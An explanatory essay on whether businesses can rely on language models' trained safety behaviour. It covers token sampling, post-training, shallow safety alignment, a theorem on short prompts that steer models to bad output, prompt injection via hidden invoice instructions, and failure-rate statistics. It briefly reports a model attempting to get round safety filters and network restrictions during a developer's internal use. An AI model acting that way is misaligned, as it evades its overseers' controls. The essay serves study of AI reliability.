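# How far businesses can rely on the trained safety behaviour of language models

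## Trained safety behaviour and what high-stakes business use asks of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, and other businesses build products on them. A bank might use a model to answer customers in its chat window, for example, or a software company might let one run commands on its servers. A model that acts through tools, by sending email, changing records or issuing payments, is called an agent, and its ability to act makes its mistakes more serious. OpenAI revised its published description of intended model behaviour in October 2026 partly because its models now "take more consequential actions in the world" (*An updated Model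 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Language models mostly refuse to help with a poisoning, follow the instructions a business gives them, and avoid deleting files that nobody asked them to delete. This is trained safety behaviour, which a model learns in training and which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is also a selling point. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has worked hard to present its model Claude as the safer choice for businesses, partly on the basis of how it trains the model. A business that chooses a model for this reason needs to know what the behaviour consists of, and whether it can rely on it where a failure could lose money or data, harm people's health, or damage the business's legal position.

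### How a model produces a response

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

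$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Suppose a customer demands a refund that the rules don't allow. The model might give a 95% probability to an opening that leads into an apology and 2% to "Sure" (the figures are made up). It will usually apologise, but if it starts with "Sure", it continues from that word, and text consistent with having agreed becomes more likely. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues give a simpler example of the same effect in *The Price of Intelligence*. A model that starts its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" may go on to invent an elaborate reason why it isn't.

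An operator, meaning the business that builds or runs the product, can often turn the randomness down until the software always takes the most probable token. Applications rarely do this, because sampling gives more varied text. It would also remove only one source of unreliability. Russinovich and colleagues point out that "99 percent reliable" has two readings. A model may recall a fact in 99 of 100 draws from the same prompt, or it may recall it for 99 of 100 reasonable ways of asking and fail on the remaining one. Always taking the top token removes the variation between draws but not the variation between phrasings, and customers phrase their requests in many ways. Their example concerns facts, but the distinction also applies to refusals, since a model generates those token by token too.

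### What post-training changes

Pre-training, the first stage, teaches a model to predict tokens in a large collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a "document generator", which will continue a document in the same genre, whether it is a recipe or a ransom note. Post-training turns this generator into an assistant and produces most of its safety behaviour.

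The simplest method is demonstration, in which the developer collects requests with good replies and trains the model to make those replies more probable. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says that the safety version uses example refusals and examples screened by category of harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons. People pick the better of two responses, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and that model's scores then guide the training of the assistant. The training makes many small adjustments to the assistant towards the responses people preferred, but never gives it a rule such as "do not reveal a customer's address" in the way a developer would give one to a database.

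Human raters are slow and see only part of what matters, so developers also train models using written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, people write the principles and an AI supplies the feedback (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). Anthropic has since extended this method so that Claude uses the company's written "constitution" to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). OpenAI trains models to reason through the text of a safety policy before they answer, a technique it calls deliberative alignment.

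Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's responses. For a prompt $\tilde{x}$ with a desired safe completion $\tilde{y}$, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures the safety loss as $-\log \pi(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The loss falls as the safe completion becomes more likely. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so an operator cares about the total probability of all the safe completions. The paper also proves that further training can keep the average safety loss within a set limit while the model gets worse on a substantial fraction of individual prompts. A buyer who relies on an average score could therefore miss this decline.

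OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models may not always behave as intended. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, is partly a target, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that production models do not yet fully reflect it. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, similarly note in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the constitution's ideals.

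### Weights, system prompt and software

When a business's assistant refuses an improper request, the business usually can't tell from the transcript what caused the refusal. There are three possible causes, and a business can rely on some much more than others.

One place a model's values can be stored is its weights. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values in late 2025. The model had learned the document in training, and the text was not in its system prompt. Anthropic later published the full document, which is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

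The other place to look for instructions is the system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. An operator can rewrite it in an afternoon, and much of its content is mundane. Lawfare quotes a line from Claude's system prompt about when to leave out bullet points. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. Anthropic wants Claude to comply as a new employee would, assuming that the airline has a reason, perhaps that it doesn't want to seem to be forecasting delays.

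A system prompt is text, and the model follows it only because post-training taught the model to give such text weight. An operator who writes "never refund more than $500" is therefore relying on trained behaviour a second time. The model also has to learn how much weight to give instructions from different sources. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's ranking: OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers (OpenAI's word for operators) direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Anthropic adds that instructions inside a document or an email count as information, not as commands. These rules are sensible, but Russinovich and colleagues observe that current models have no rigorous separation between the channel for instructions and the channel for data.

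Unlike trained safety behaviour, software outside the model can enforce deterministic limits. If the payment service rejects every refund above $500, no such refund goes through, whatever the model outputs. Filters, which are separate classifiers that inspect text or actions and can block them, also sit outside the model but, like the model, are probabilistic.

A deployed system includes the model, its instructions, tools, data, filters and permissions, and the people around it. OpenAI makes the same distinction between model and system when it notes that its Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) argues that safety should be enforced entirely by a deterministic layer around the model, because forcing the variability out of the weights risks ruining what makes the model useful. This is persuasive for a payment ceiling, but less so for a requirement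 that nobody knows how to write as a check, such as "give no harmful advice", because the outer layer then has little to enforce. Shoham (2025), in *AI 'prompt and pray' hasn't cut it in the enterprise*, says that language models in companies always sit inside a larger system. He co-founded an AI company and has an interest in this conclusion, but the description is fair. Claims about the safety of a model and of a deployed system therefore need separate evidence.

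### Safety failures and plain mistakes

A safety failure is a response or action that breaks a stated safety requirement. Many errors, such as an assistant giving the wrong founding year for a company, are not safety failures.

Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that must reply to a customer's email with a discounted price, using an internal price list and a purchase history. The model might paste the entire price list into the reply. Every figure would be correct and no attacker would be involved, but the business would have disclosed confidential data.

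The two overlap where people act on what the model tells them. One of the paper's medical examples is the claim that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia, when insulin would lower blood sugar further and could kill the patient. In a subtler example, a source text on bacterial meningitis prescribes an antibiotic together with a steroid that reduces complications. The summary gives the correct antibiotic dose and contains no false statements, but it omits the steroid. An assistant that promises a full refund on a cancelled policy, when the terms allow half, is also part of this overlap if the operator has forbidden commitments outside the terms. Training a model to refuse does little to prevent errors like these, because they occur in answers to ordinary questions that the model has no reason to refuse.

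### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes if a failure would do serious damage, if nobody could undo it, if there would be many failures, or if the law forbids even one. Any one of these conditions is enough.

The stakes of a business use depend partly on how much harm an error can do. A bank's assistant that misstates opening hours wastes a customer's trip, while one that sends a transfer to the wrong account may leave the customer unable to pay rent. A wrong drug dose can kill a patient.

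Whether an action can be reversed depends as much on the circumstances as on the action itself. If a software operations agent deletes a live database, a company with a tested backup may face an hour of disruption, while one without could go out of business. An insurer can reclaim a mistaken payment, with effort and some ill will, but a diagnosis can't be made private again once a stranger has read it. Under OpenAI's guidance, models should favour reversible actions and keep irreversible ones to a minimum. This is a good disposition to train, but a model rarely has information about the safeguards around it.

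When a business uses a model at high volume, even rare failures happen regularly. A model that misreads a clause can also get the same kind of file wrong in every branch at once, whereas a clerk's misreading usually affects only that clerk's own files. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes the worry that one shared model could cause many losses at once.

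A failure that breaches a legal duty can be serious even when nobody loses anything. A hospital owes its patients confidentiality, and a bank must not pay people under sanctions. A business keeps these duties when it buys the model from someone else. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators who build on Claude take responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms.

Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules make most sense when the consequences of errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, as it more or less is for high-stakes operators. Yet Anthropic generally prefers to develop judgement in Claude, because rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee, and it accepts some loss of predictability as a result. Buyers may not notice this tension. Anthropic's preference may well be right for a general-purpose model, but it leaves high-stakes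 operators to find the missing predictability elsewhere in the deployed system.

### An insurer's assistant

Insurers are already building such agents. Allstate runs a customer-service agent called Ask Allstate, and its chief executive, Tom Wilson, has told analysts to expect a personal assistant in early 2027 for customers who prefer to have a machine handle their transactions (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). The assistant will also work with other companies' assistants, so it may be talking to software instead of a person.

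Consider, then, an invented insurer, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Its assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a year, or nearly two a minute around the clock. It reads the documents that customers send with their claims, such as repair invoices and doctors' letters, and it can pay refunds without a human's approval. The insurer sets these safety requirements:

- The assistant makes no payment outside the terms of the policy.
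- It discloses no other customer's data.
- It gives no harmful advice, such as telling someone who smells gas to stay and photograph the damage.

A payment has to pass through the insurer's own software before any money moves, and the assistant can't disclose a record it can't access. Advice goes straight from the model to the customer, so the advice requirement depends most on training. The insurer can't solve this by having the assistant decline whatever looks doubtful. Declining a legitimate request is over-refusal, and an assistant that refused everything would meet all the requirements but be useless. Askell and Carlsmith likewise write that unhelpfulness from Claude is never automatically safe.

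If one conversation in 10,000 broke a requirement, the insurer would have a hundred safety failures a year, and a member of staff who read a few dozen transcripts would probably see none of them. Most of those transcripts would show polite people asking about their premiums. The insurer needs to know whether the safety behaviour also holds in harder cases. Someone may push against it, as when a customer argues for a refund for an hour or a repair shop hides instructions in an invoice. Someone may make an honest mistake, such as typing the wrong policy number or leaving an ambiguous line in the system prompt. Conditions may also change, for example when a storm triples the number of claims or the developer replaces the model.

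## Why training produces a tendency and not a guarantee

The insurer might ask its supplier to promise that the assistant will never tell a customer who smells gas to stay in the house. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that much for its models. A common argument holds that no developer could make such a promise honestly, however much it spent on training. It has four premises:

- Training covers finitely many situations, and customers keep producing new ones.
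- The same weights generate the safe answers and the unsafe ones.
- The operator's instructions and the material the model reads arrive as one stream of text.
- Nothing inside the model compares a particular answer with a rule before the answer goes out.

All four claims are roughly true of current models, but they don't support the conclusion equally well. Some support it much less when an operator narrows what the system has to do.

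### Finitely many examples

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a message of only twenty tokens can take about $10^{94}$ forms. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the examples in any training set. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that this affects every training method. Whether the developer uses people's preferences, example answers or written principles, the model has to generalise from a finite set to situations outside it.

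Finite training can produce a rule that applies to unlimited cases. Children, for example, learn to add from a few hundred sums and can then add numbers that nobody has ever written down. But it is hard to find out whether a model has learned such a rule. Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an open-ended set of inputs. An auditor could inspect the model's weights instead of its answers, but the computation soon becomes too hard. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as the network grows.

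These results matter much less if there are few possible inputs. If the insurer replaced free conversation with a menu of forty questions and turned off sampling, its staff could read all forty answers in a morning. But the assistant in the example has to handle whatever people type and whatever their doctors write. Long conversations make the problem worse because, as Russinovich and colleagues note, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers can easily push it outside the range where post-training works.

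### One set of weights, one stream of text

Post-training adjusts the weights that pre-training produced, and traces of the earlier model remain. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models to reason about safety before answering, using reasoning written by seven other models. They drew eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests that got an unsafe answer on a single draw, more than half of the eight answers were safe, so the same weights were generating both. The trained model's token probabilities were closer to those of the model it had started from on the unsafe answers than on the safe ones.

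The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and a bank would probably buy a far larger one, so the failure rates won't apply to it. The mechanism plausibly still applies, since the large developers also adjust a pre-trained model.

Großmann argues that useful and harmful abilities can rely on the same knowledge. Deleting dangerous knowledge would be cleaner than training a model not to use it, but it could therefore remove useful abilities too. For example, an assistant that can tell customers which documents support a claim for water damage can also tell a dishonest customer which ones to forge.

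The premise about a single stream of text is weaker, because engineers build models that way at present but don't have to. Developers can mark which text is an instruction and which is only material to read, and train the model to treat the two differently. Russinovich and colleagues consider this promising, but respecting the marks is still learned behaviour, and they expect it to fail sometimes on material unlike the training examples. An assistant that reads repair invoices from strangers is far more exposed to this problem than one that summarises only its operator's own manuals.

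### From the first few words to written reasoning

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training was doing less than its results suggested. The study compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google, with versions that had only been through pre-training. The two differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. The safety-trained models had learned to open with words such as "I cannot", and text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Even the versions without safety training gave mostly safe answers when the researchers supplied those opening words. If a safety-trained model began its answer some other way, the training would do little to bring the later tokens back to a refusal.

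Much of this comes from the training data. People who write example answers don't start on harmful instructions and then refuse halfway, so the data contained no examples of a model recovering from a bad start. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opened with a refusal was almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later words are less informative for training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial examples that begin with harmful text and turn into refusals. The training then affected later parts of the answer too, and failures fell considerably but did not disappear.

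Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes about a safety policy. This may explain why the three safest of the 32 open models compared in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) were all reasoning models. But the written reasoning seems to have less effect on whether a model refuses than a reader would suppose. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier could predict whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The models often appeared to weigh one side and then the other in their reasoning, but about 74% of these apparent changes of mind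 came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues compared different models, each with its own training, whereas Ri and colleagues also compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on left the verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and it never made a model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Some of the safety of reasoning models may therefore come from their training rather than from the reasoning that users see. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that in several models, safety got worse as reasoning got longer.

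The problem that Qi and colleagues described persists. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) calls current safety training shallow and proposes training the model to write an explicit assessment of the request before it answers, which spreads the effect of training beyond the first few tokens.

For multi-step problems, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between proposing the next step from learned associations and control, which concerns whether anything verifies or reverses that step. Safety training changes what the model is likely to propose. It makes bad answers rarer in general, but it does not check each answer before it goes out. Models that reason about a policy are only a partial exception, because the same weights write both the answer and the assessment of it. That assessment can be useful, but it can also fail.

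### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Some unsafe probability therefore remains after training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about what a prompt can do with that remainder. They treat the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

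Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes before. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, the log-probability of each further sentence must be higher under that component than under the good one, by more than $\beta$ on average.

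A prompt then works like evidence about which component is writing. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so a small $\alpha$ doesn't hold out for long. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

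sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and take $\beta=5$, the low end of the range they estimate for Llama models. Four sentences are then enough. If the developer makes the bad component another million times rarer, the attacker needs seven. A protective system prompt raises the requirement in proportion to its own length, and in a conversation the model's own good replies raise it further.

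Researchers also tested this on a chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the component that produces bad behaviour from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable as a substitute and fed its sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem covers less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, which includes almost every behaviour, because the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. (Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens, but it selects them by probability, not harm.) The proof, however, requires a component of the model's distribution that stays bad in every context. Any distribution can be split mathematically into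 two parts, but a model that gives one bad answer in a million doesn't necessarily contain a part that would keep giving them. Wolf and colleagues offer some experimental support for treating a model as a mixture of good and bad components, but they leave the question of how well this describes real models to future work.

The result also shows only that such a prompt exists, so it doesn't estimate how often a customer would send one. The scores apply to single sentences rather than whole answers. The prompt lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may work too, which is worse for operators. The result covers text going into a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to a payment limit in the insurer's own software.

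### Negligible probabilities and restricted settings

A probability above zero can still be too small to matter. If the assistant broke a requirement once in a trillion conversations, the insurer would expect one failure in a million years and could ignore the risk. The impossibility argument is compatible with both this rate and the hundred failures a year in the earlier example. But Wolf's arithmetic means that the probability of failure can be negligible with ordinary customers and large with someone who chooses their words carefully, so calling it negligible is meaningful only for stated conditions.

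Großmann is aware of this reply. In his November 2026 paper, he argues that alignment is ill-defined, that it is unsolvable where it is defined, and that solving it would not make society safe. The argument about solvability is the one that matters to an operator. It relies on the limits on checking a finished model, and on the fact that training optimises a stand-in for what people want, such as a rater's approval, which can differ from what they actually want. He then argues that near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough, because of the effect of sheer volume, because one failure can spread to other systems, and because competitive pressure may favour systems that behave worse over time.

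He also concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. The mathematical results he cites are about worst cases, and he says they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. His example of a target that can be specified explicitly is keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, which is close to what the insurer wants for payments. He accepts too that a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier could together give a quantitative guarantee, although it would be only as good as the specification and the world model.

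For a business, then, the title of his paper is stronger than its argument. It may well be impossible to guarantee that a model is aligned with human values in every situation. But preventing payments outside the terms of the policy is a much narrower goal, and the insurer doesn't have to rely on training alone to achieve it.

### A clerk and a model with the same error rate

Human staff also make mistakes and fall for tricks. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft take some comfort from this, because organisations have had millennia of practice at building dependable processes around fallible people. A business can train, test and monitor its models much as it trains, vets and monitors its staff. This is a good answer to the view that one unreliable part makes the whole unreliable, but it works less well if the checks that suit people don't suit models.

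*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, gives reasons to expect that checks designed for human mistakes will be a poor fit for models. Casinos rotate their dealers because people tire, and hospitals count the instruments after surgery. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what someone knows, and the person will often admit to not knowing. The essay describes models' mistakes as scattered across subjects and delivered with full confidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its examples are dated, but its advice to fit the checks to the mistakes still holds.

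Suppose the insurer can employ either fifty clerks or the assistant, and either would make one wrong payment in 10,000 conversations, or about a hundred a year. The clerks make errors for different reasons. One misreads dates late in the day, and another gives way to customers who cry. Every copy of the assistant runs on the same weights, so all copies share the same weak point. Suppose that weak point is backdated policies, and the assistant handles 200 of them a year and gets half wrong. If the insurer then takes over a rival and receives 20,000 claims on backdated policies, the assistant would make 10,000 wrong payments. The clerks would make two at their usual rate, or 200 if the unfamiliar paperwork made them a hundred times worse.

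Statistics can describe the difference without the story. If $N$ conversations each fail with probability $p$, and the failures in any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the yearly total is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Suppose an insurer's model handles a million conversations a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a wrong payment. The average is then 100 wrong payments a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 10, so nearly every year has between 70 and 130. A correlation of only 0.0001 between failures raises the standard deviation to about 100. The average stays the same, but the insurer now has to plan for years with several hundred wrong payments.

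Shared weak points also make a second opinion less valuable. If a colleague who misses one error in a hundred reviews the clerks' payments, about one wrong payment a year gets through. If a second copy of the assistant reviews the first copy's payments and has the same trouble with backdated policies, it might miss ninety of the hundred. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that a model tends to overlook the same security flaws when checking code as when writing it. Asking the same model several times helps with random errors, but Cai and colleagues note that it doesn't help with an error the model makes every time.

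Using another company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions rather than safety failures, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of surprising agreement depends on what one would have expected from independent models. Still, the fact that two models come from different companies doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

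The thought experiment makes the model look a little worse than it is. Fifty clerks who learned from the same faulty manual would also share a weak point. Sharing a weak point also has an advantage, because a tester who finds it in one copy of the model has found it in all of them, and one correction can reach every copy the same day. A model's weak points are more like a design fault in a car's brakes than like wear. Brakes wear out at different times, so a second brake gives real protection. A design fault is in every car, so a second brake of the same design is much less useful, but the manufacturer can recall the cars.

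The argument still supports the claim that training alone can't guarantee safe behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs, and that the remaining failures may occur together. Whether the behaviour is reliable enough for business use depends on how often it fails in the conversations a particular system has, which the four premises don't establish.

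## Measuring how often safety behaviour fails

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, reports two failure rates that count different failures in different traffic. They can both be right even though one is more than 300 times the other. When Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, 3.66% of the answers helped with the harm. When it monitored its own internal use of the model, it detected attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

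A failure probability therefore means little until someone says what counts as a failure and what people were asking the system to do. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use its operational profile. If inputs of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of the traffic and fail with probability $p_i$, the overall failure probability is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

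To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 950,000 of the insurer's million conversations a year are routine questions, and one in 100,000 of these ends in a safety failure. Another 49,000 involve claims documents and fail once in 1,000. The last 1,000 contain a request for something harmful and fail once in 25. The expected failures per year are 9.5, 49 and 40, so the overall rate is just under one in 10,000, and about 90% of the failures come from 5% of the conversations. A random sample of transcripts would be mostly routine questions, which rarely fail, and a test using only harmful requests would miss more than half of the failures. Testing each type separately and weighting the results by each type's share of conversations is more efficient, provided that the insurer knows those shares.

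### From a rate to a number of incidents

If a system handles $Q$ conversations and each fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $Q\times p$, whether or not the failures are independent. For the insurer, with 1,000,000 conversations a year and a failure probability of 0.0001, that is 100 failures a year.

The chance of at least one failure in $n$ conversations does depend on independence. If they are independent, it is

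$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The insurer's assistant holds about 2,740 conversations a day. At one failure per 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one failure is 24% on a given day and 85% in a given week. At one per million, the chance is still 63% over a year.

The same formula matters for agents, which may call the model many times in one task. Suppose that Opus 5 misbehaved in exactly 0.01% of completions, the upper limit Anthropic reported, and that a task took 100 completions. If the incidents were independent, about 1% of tasks would contain at least one. They probably cluster, since a blocked network connection can lead to several in a row, so fewer tasks would be affected but each affected task would have more to clean up. An operator needs to know whether a published rate is per completion, per conversation or per task before applying the formula.

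### What a clean test can show

Suppose that the insurer's testers run $n$ independent trials and see no failures. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound: if the true rate were any higher than $3/n$, a clean run would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance.

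To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the insurer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is roughly a day of its traffic. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, or eleven days, and showing one below one in a million takes three million trials, or three years. If a single failure occurs, the number of trials needed for one in a million rises to about 4.7 million.

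When a test does turn up failures, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful output. Let $F(q)$ be the number of failures in $n$ independent trials that each fail with probability $q$. If the testers saw $x$ failures, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

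$$\Pr[F(p_L)\ge x]=0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[F(p_U)\le x]=0.025$$ The lower bound is the rate at which seeing $x$ or more failures would be a 2.5% fluke, and the upper bound is the rate at which seeing $x$ or fewer would be. With no failures, the lower bound is zero and the upper one is about $3.7/n$. It is a little looser than the rule of three because the interval reserves half of its 5% error for the other side.

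One failure in 10,000 trials gives a confidence interval of about 2.5 to about 557 failures per million, so the insurer could expect anything from three failures a year to more than five hundred.

These formulas treat every trial as a fresh, independent draw from the operational profile, and real tests often aren't like that. Testers may write a hundred scenarios and run each of them a hundred times, for instance. If two runs of one scenario have correlation $\rho$ and there are $m$ runs per scenario, $n$ trials carry roughly as much information as

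$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the insurer's 10,000 trials are worth about 198, and a clean result supports a bound near 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

The grader makes mistakes too. It is usually another language model, because three million conversations are too many for people to read. If it misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate from a clean run rises by a quarter. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, three million trials produce 3,000 false alarms, which someone has to read before the insurer can call the run clean.

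### Ninety prompts, a hundred times each

Safety benchmarks usually give a model each prompt once or a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeats each prompt many times and counts the failures, a method adapted from electronics, where engineers stress components to expose faults sooner. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of eighteen risk categories. Each prompt ran a hundred times at temperature zero, the setting that makes the software favour the most probable token. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers.

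For two of the four models, Broadwater converted the results into expected incidents per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also answers that don't explicitly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma looks about four times as bad as GPT-OSS on the first definition, eleven times as bad on the second, and two and a half times as bad on the third. Gemma often hedges or changes the subject without refusing, while GPT-OSS produces a fair amount of nonsense. A bank might not care whether its assistant refuses or changes the subject, but it would care about nonsense. A buyer therefore has to choose a definition before comparing suppliers, and that choice can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

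All 90 prompts come from a safety benchmark, so the figure of 5,361 incidents per 100,000 queries applies to queries of that kind, and few businesses receive only such queries. Broadwater says the estimates hold only for the profile tested. The hundred runs of each prompt are also far from a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because they share the same prompt. If every run of a given prompt had the same outcome, the 9,000 answers would provide only as much evidence as 90, and the interval around Gemma's 5.4% would widen from about 5–6% to roughly 2–12%.

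Broadwater's main claim is that benchmarks with few samples miss failures. When each prompt ran three times, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. But applying the same scoring scheme to the labels from the hundred-run test gives about 0.88 and 0.92. More runs make an average more precise but shouldn't lower it by that much, so something else probably differed between the two tests. Broadwater is right that more runs leave fewer prompts with no failures, since each run is another chance to fail. This is a good reason not to trust a prompt that has passed once.

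Reducing the randomness of the models' output didn't eliminate the failures. It may have made GPT-OSS fail more often, since its failure rate was about 8% at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8. The other three models changed little. All four were small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other three are open models with at most about 20 billion parameters. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to those of the models a bank would buy now, but the lesson about definitions still applies.

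### Failures too rare to sample

If a model fails on a prompt once in a million draws on average, a thousand draws will almost certainly contain no failures, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the failure rate will then be zero. The tester can't tell from those draws whether the model sometimes fails on that prompt or never does.

Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem by working directly with the model's probabilities. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. The whole tree is too large to search, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the answer. But the true probability of a harmful answer is at least the combined probability of the harmful answers found in any part of the tree. The search guesses where to look by following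 branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. Wrong guesses waste time but don't invalidate this lower bound.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the best ways to rob a bank. With a limit of a thousand tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and put the probability of one between zero and 10%. With the same limit and settings, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 1.3 in a million, though the gap between that figure and 10% is still enormous.

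A lower bound of this kind can show that a model fails too often, but it can't show that failures are rare. For that, a business needs an upper bound, which is usually what it wants. The proof also covers only one fixed prompt and assumes that harmful outputs are judged correctly. In some experiments, that judgement was a check for a few forbidden words. The search requires access to the model's internal state, which a business doesn't have if it rents the model through a web service.

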